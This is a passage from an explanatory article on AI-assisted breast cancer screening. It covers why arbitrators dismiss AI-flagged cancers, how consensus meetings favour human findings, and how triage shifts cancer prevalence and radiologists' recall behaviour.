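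Warren and colleagues offer several reasons for the dismissals. About three quarters of these women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all AI cases in arbitration, and a shadow that hasn't changed for years is less worrying. The AI did not analyse the earlier images. It had also placed more false marks on the dismissed cancers than on other cancers, and the screen showed no scores to separate strong marks from weak ones. The arbitrators' task was also difficult because 93% of the cases they saw were healthy. Several of the researchers work for Google.

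A consensus meeting may also favour human findings because a radiologist can explain them. Eisemann and colleagues report that in Germany both initial readers attend the meeting. An AI that only draws a box cannot explain what looked suspicious or answer the other readers' doubts. No study here tested whether an explanation would change the decision.

People dismiss each other's correct findings too. In a Norwegian programme, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022) found that one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as negative in 23% of screen-detected cancers. Women cleared at a consensus meeting were more likely to have cancer later than women cleared by both radiologists. In Switzerland, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025) reports that in 26.1% of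 interval cancers, radiologists had noticed an abnormality at the previous screening and discussed it at consensus. The London arbitrators kept 41% of the later cancers flagged by two people and 25% of those flagged by a person and AI. They therefore dismissed a larger share when AI was involved, but they also dismissed many without it.

### How triage changes the way people read

Triage affects radiologists even if they never see the AI's marks, because it changes how common cancer is among the images they read. Here are invented figures for 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer:

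| List | Mammograms | Cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without triage | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Remainder after the AI removes half | 5,000 | 49 | 1.0% |
| Low scores, for one radiologist | 9,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| High scores, for two radiologists | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |

People tend to miss more cancers when cancer is rare and raise more false alarms when it is common. This prevalence effect also appeared in earlier experiments with tools and blood cells. Some adjustment for prevalence is sensible. If a shadow is 25 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women, a woman with that shadow has about a 3% chance of cancer if she is in the low-score list and 51% if she is in the high-score list. But this calculation treats the shadow and the AI's score as separate evidence. If the shadow caused the high score, a radiologist who becomes more suspicious because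 of the list is counting the shadow twice.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, first without AI and then with it. Half of the women had cancer, an extreme proportion, and the researchers did not tell the radiologists how common cancer was.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
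|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to recall patients. Prevalence probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the original readers were different people, who had earlier images and were deciding about real patients. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and its answers moved the radiologists back towards that threshold. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it. They were more likely to abandon a suspicion based on a subtle sign, such as distorted tissue, than one based on calcium deposits.

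Triage in practice usually changes prevalence much less. Jeremy Wolfe, whose experiments helped establish the prevalence effect, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half the cases would raise prevalence only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Radiologists might still react strongly if they believed the remaining cases were much riskier. Separate lists, which MASAI used for single and double reading, create a bigger contrast in prevalence. Gommers notes that only experienced radiologists read the single-reading lists.

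Very few of the mammograms that the AI tags as normal may show cancer. At the rate in PRAIM, a radiologist who read 10,000 of them a year would find one or two cancers, which makes it hard to stay alert and gives little feedback on what they miss.

The simulations that support triage apply old readings to the new lists, so they cannot show whether radiologists read differently when cancer is more or less common in a list. If higher prevalence makes radiologists recall more healthy women, triage may reduce recalls by less than the simulations predict. A programme can check this by tracking recalls, detected cancers and interval cancers separately for each list, since an overall average could hide more false alarms in one list and more missed cancers in the other.
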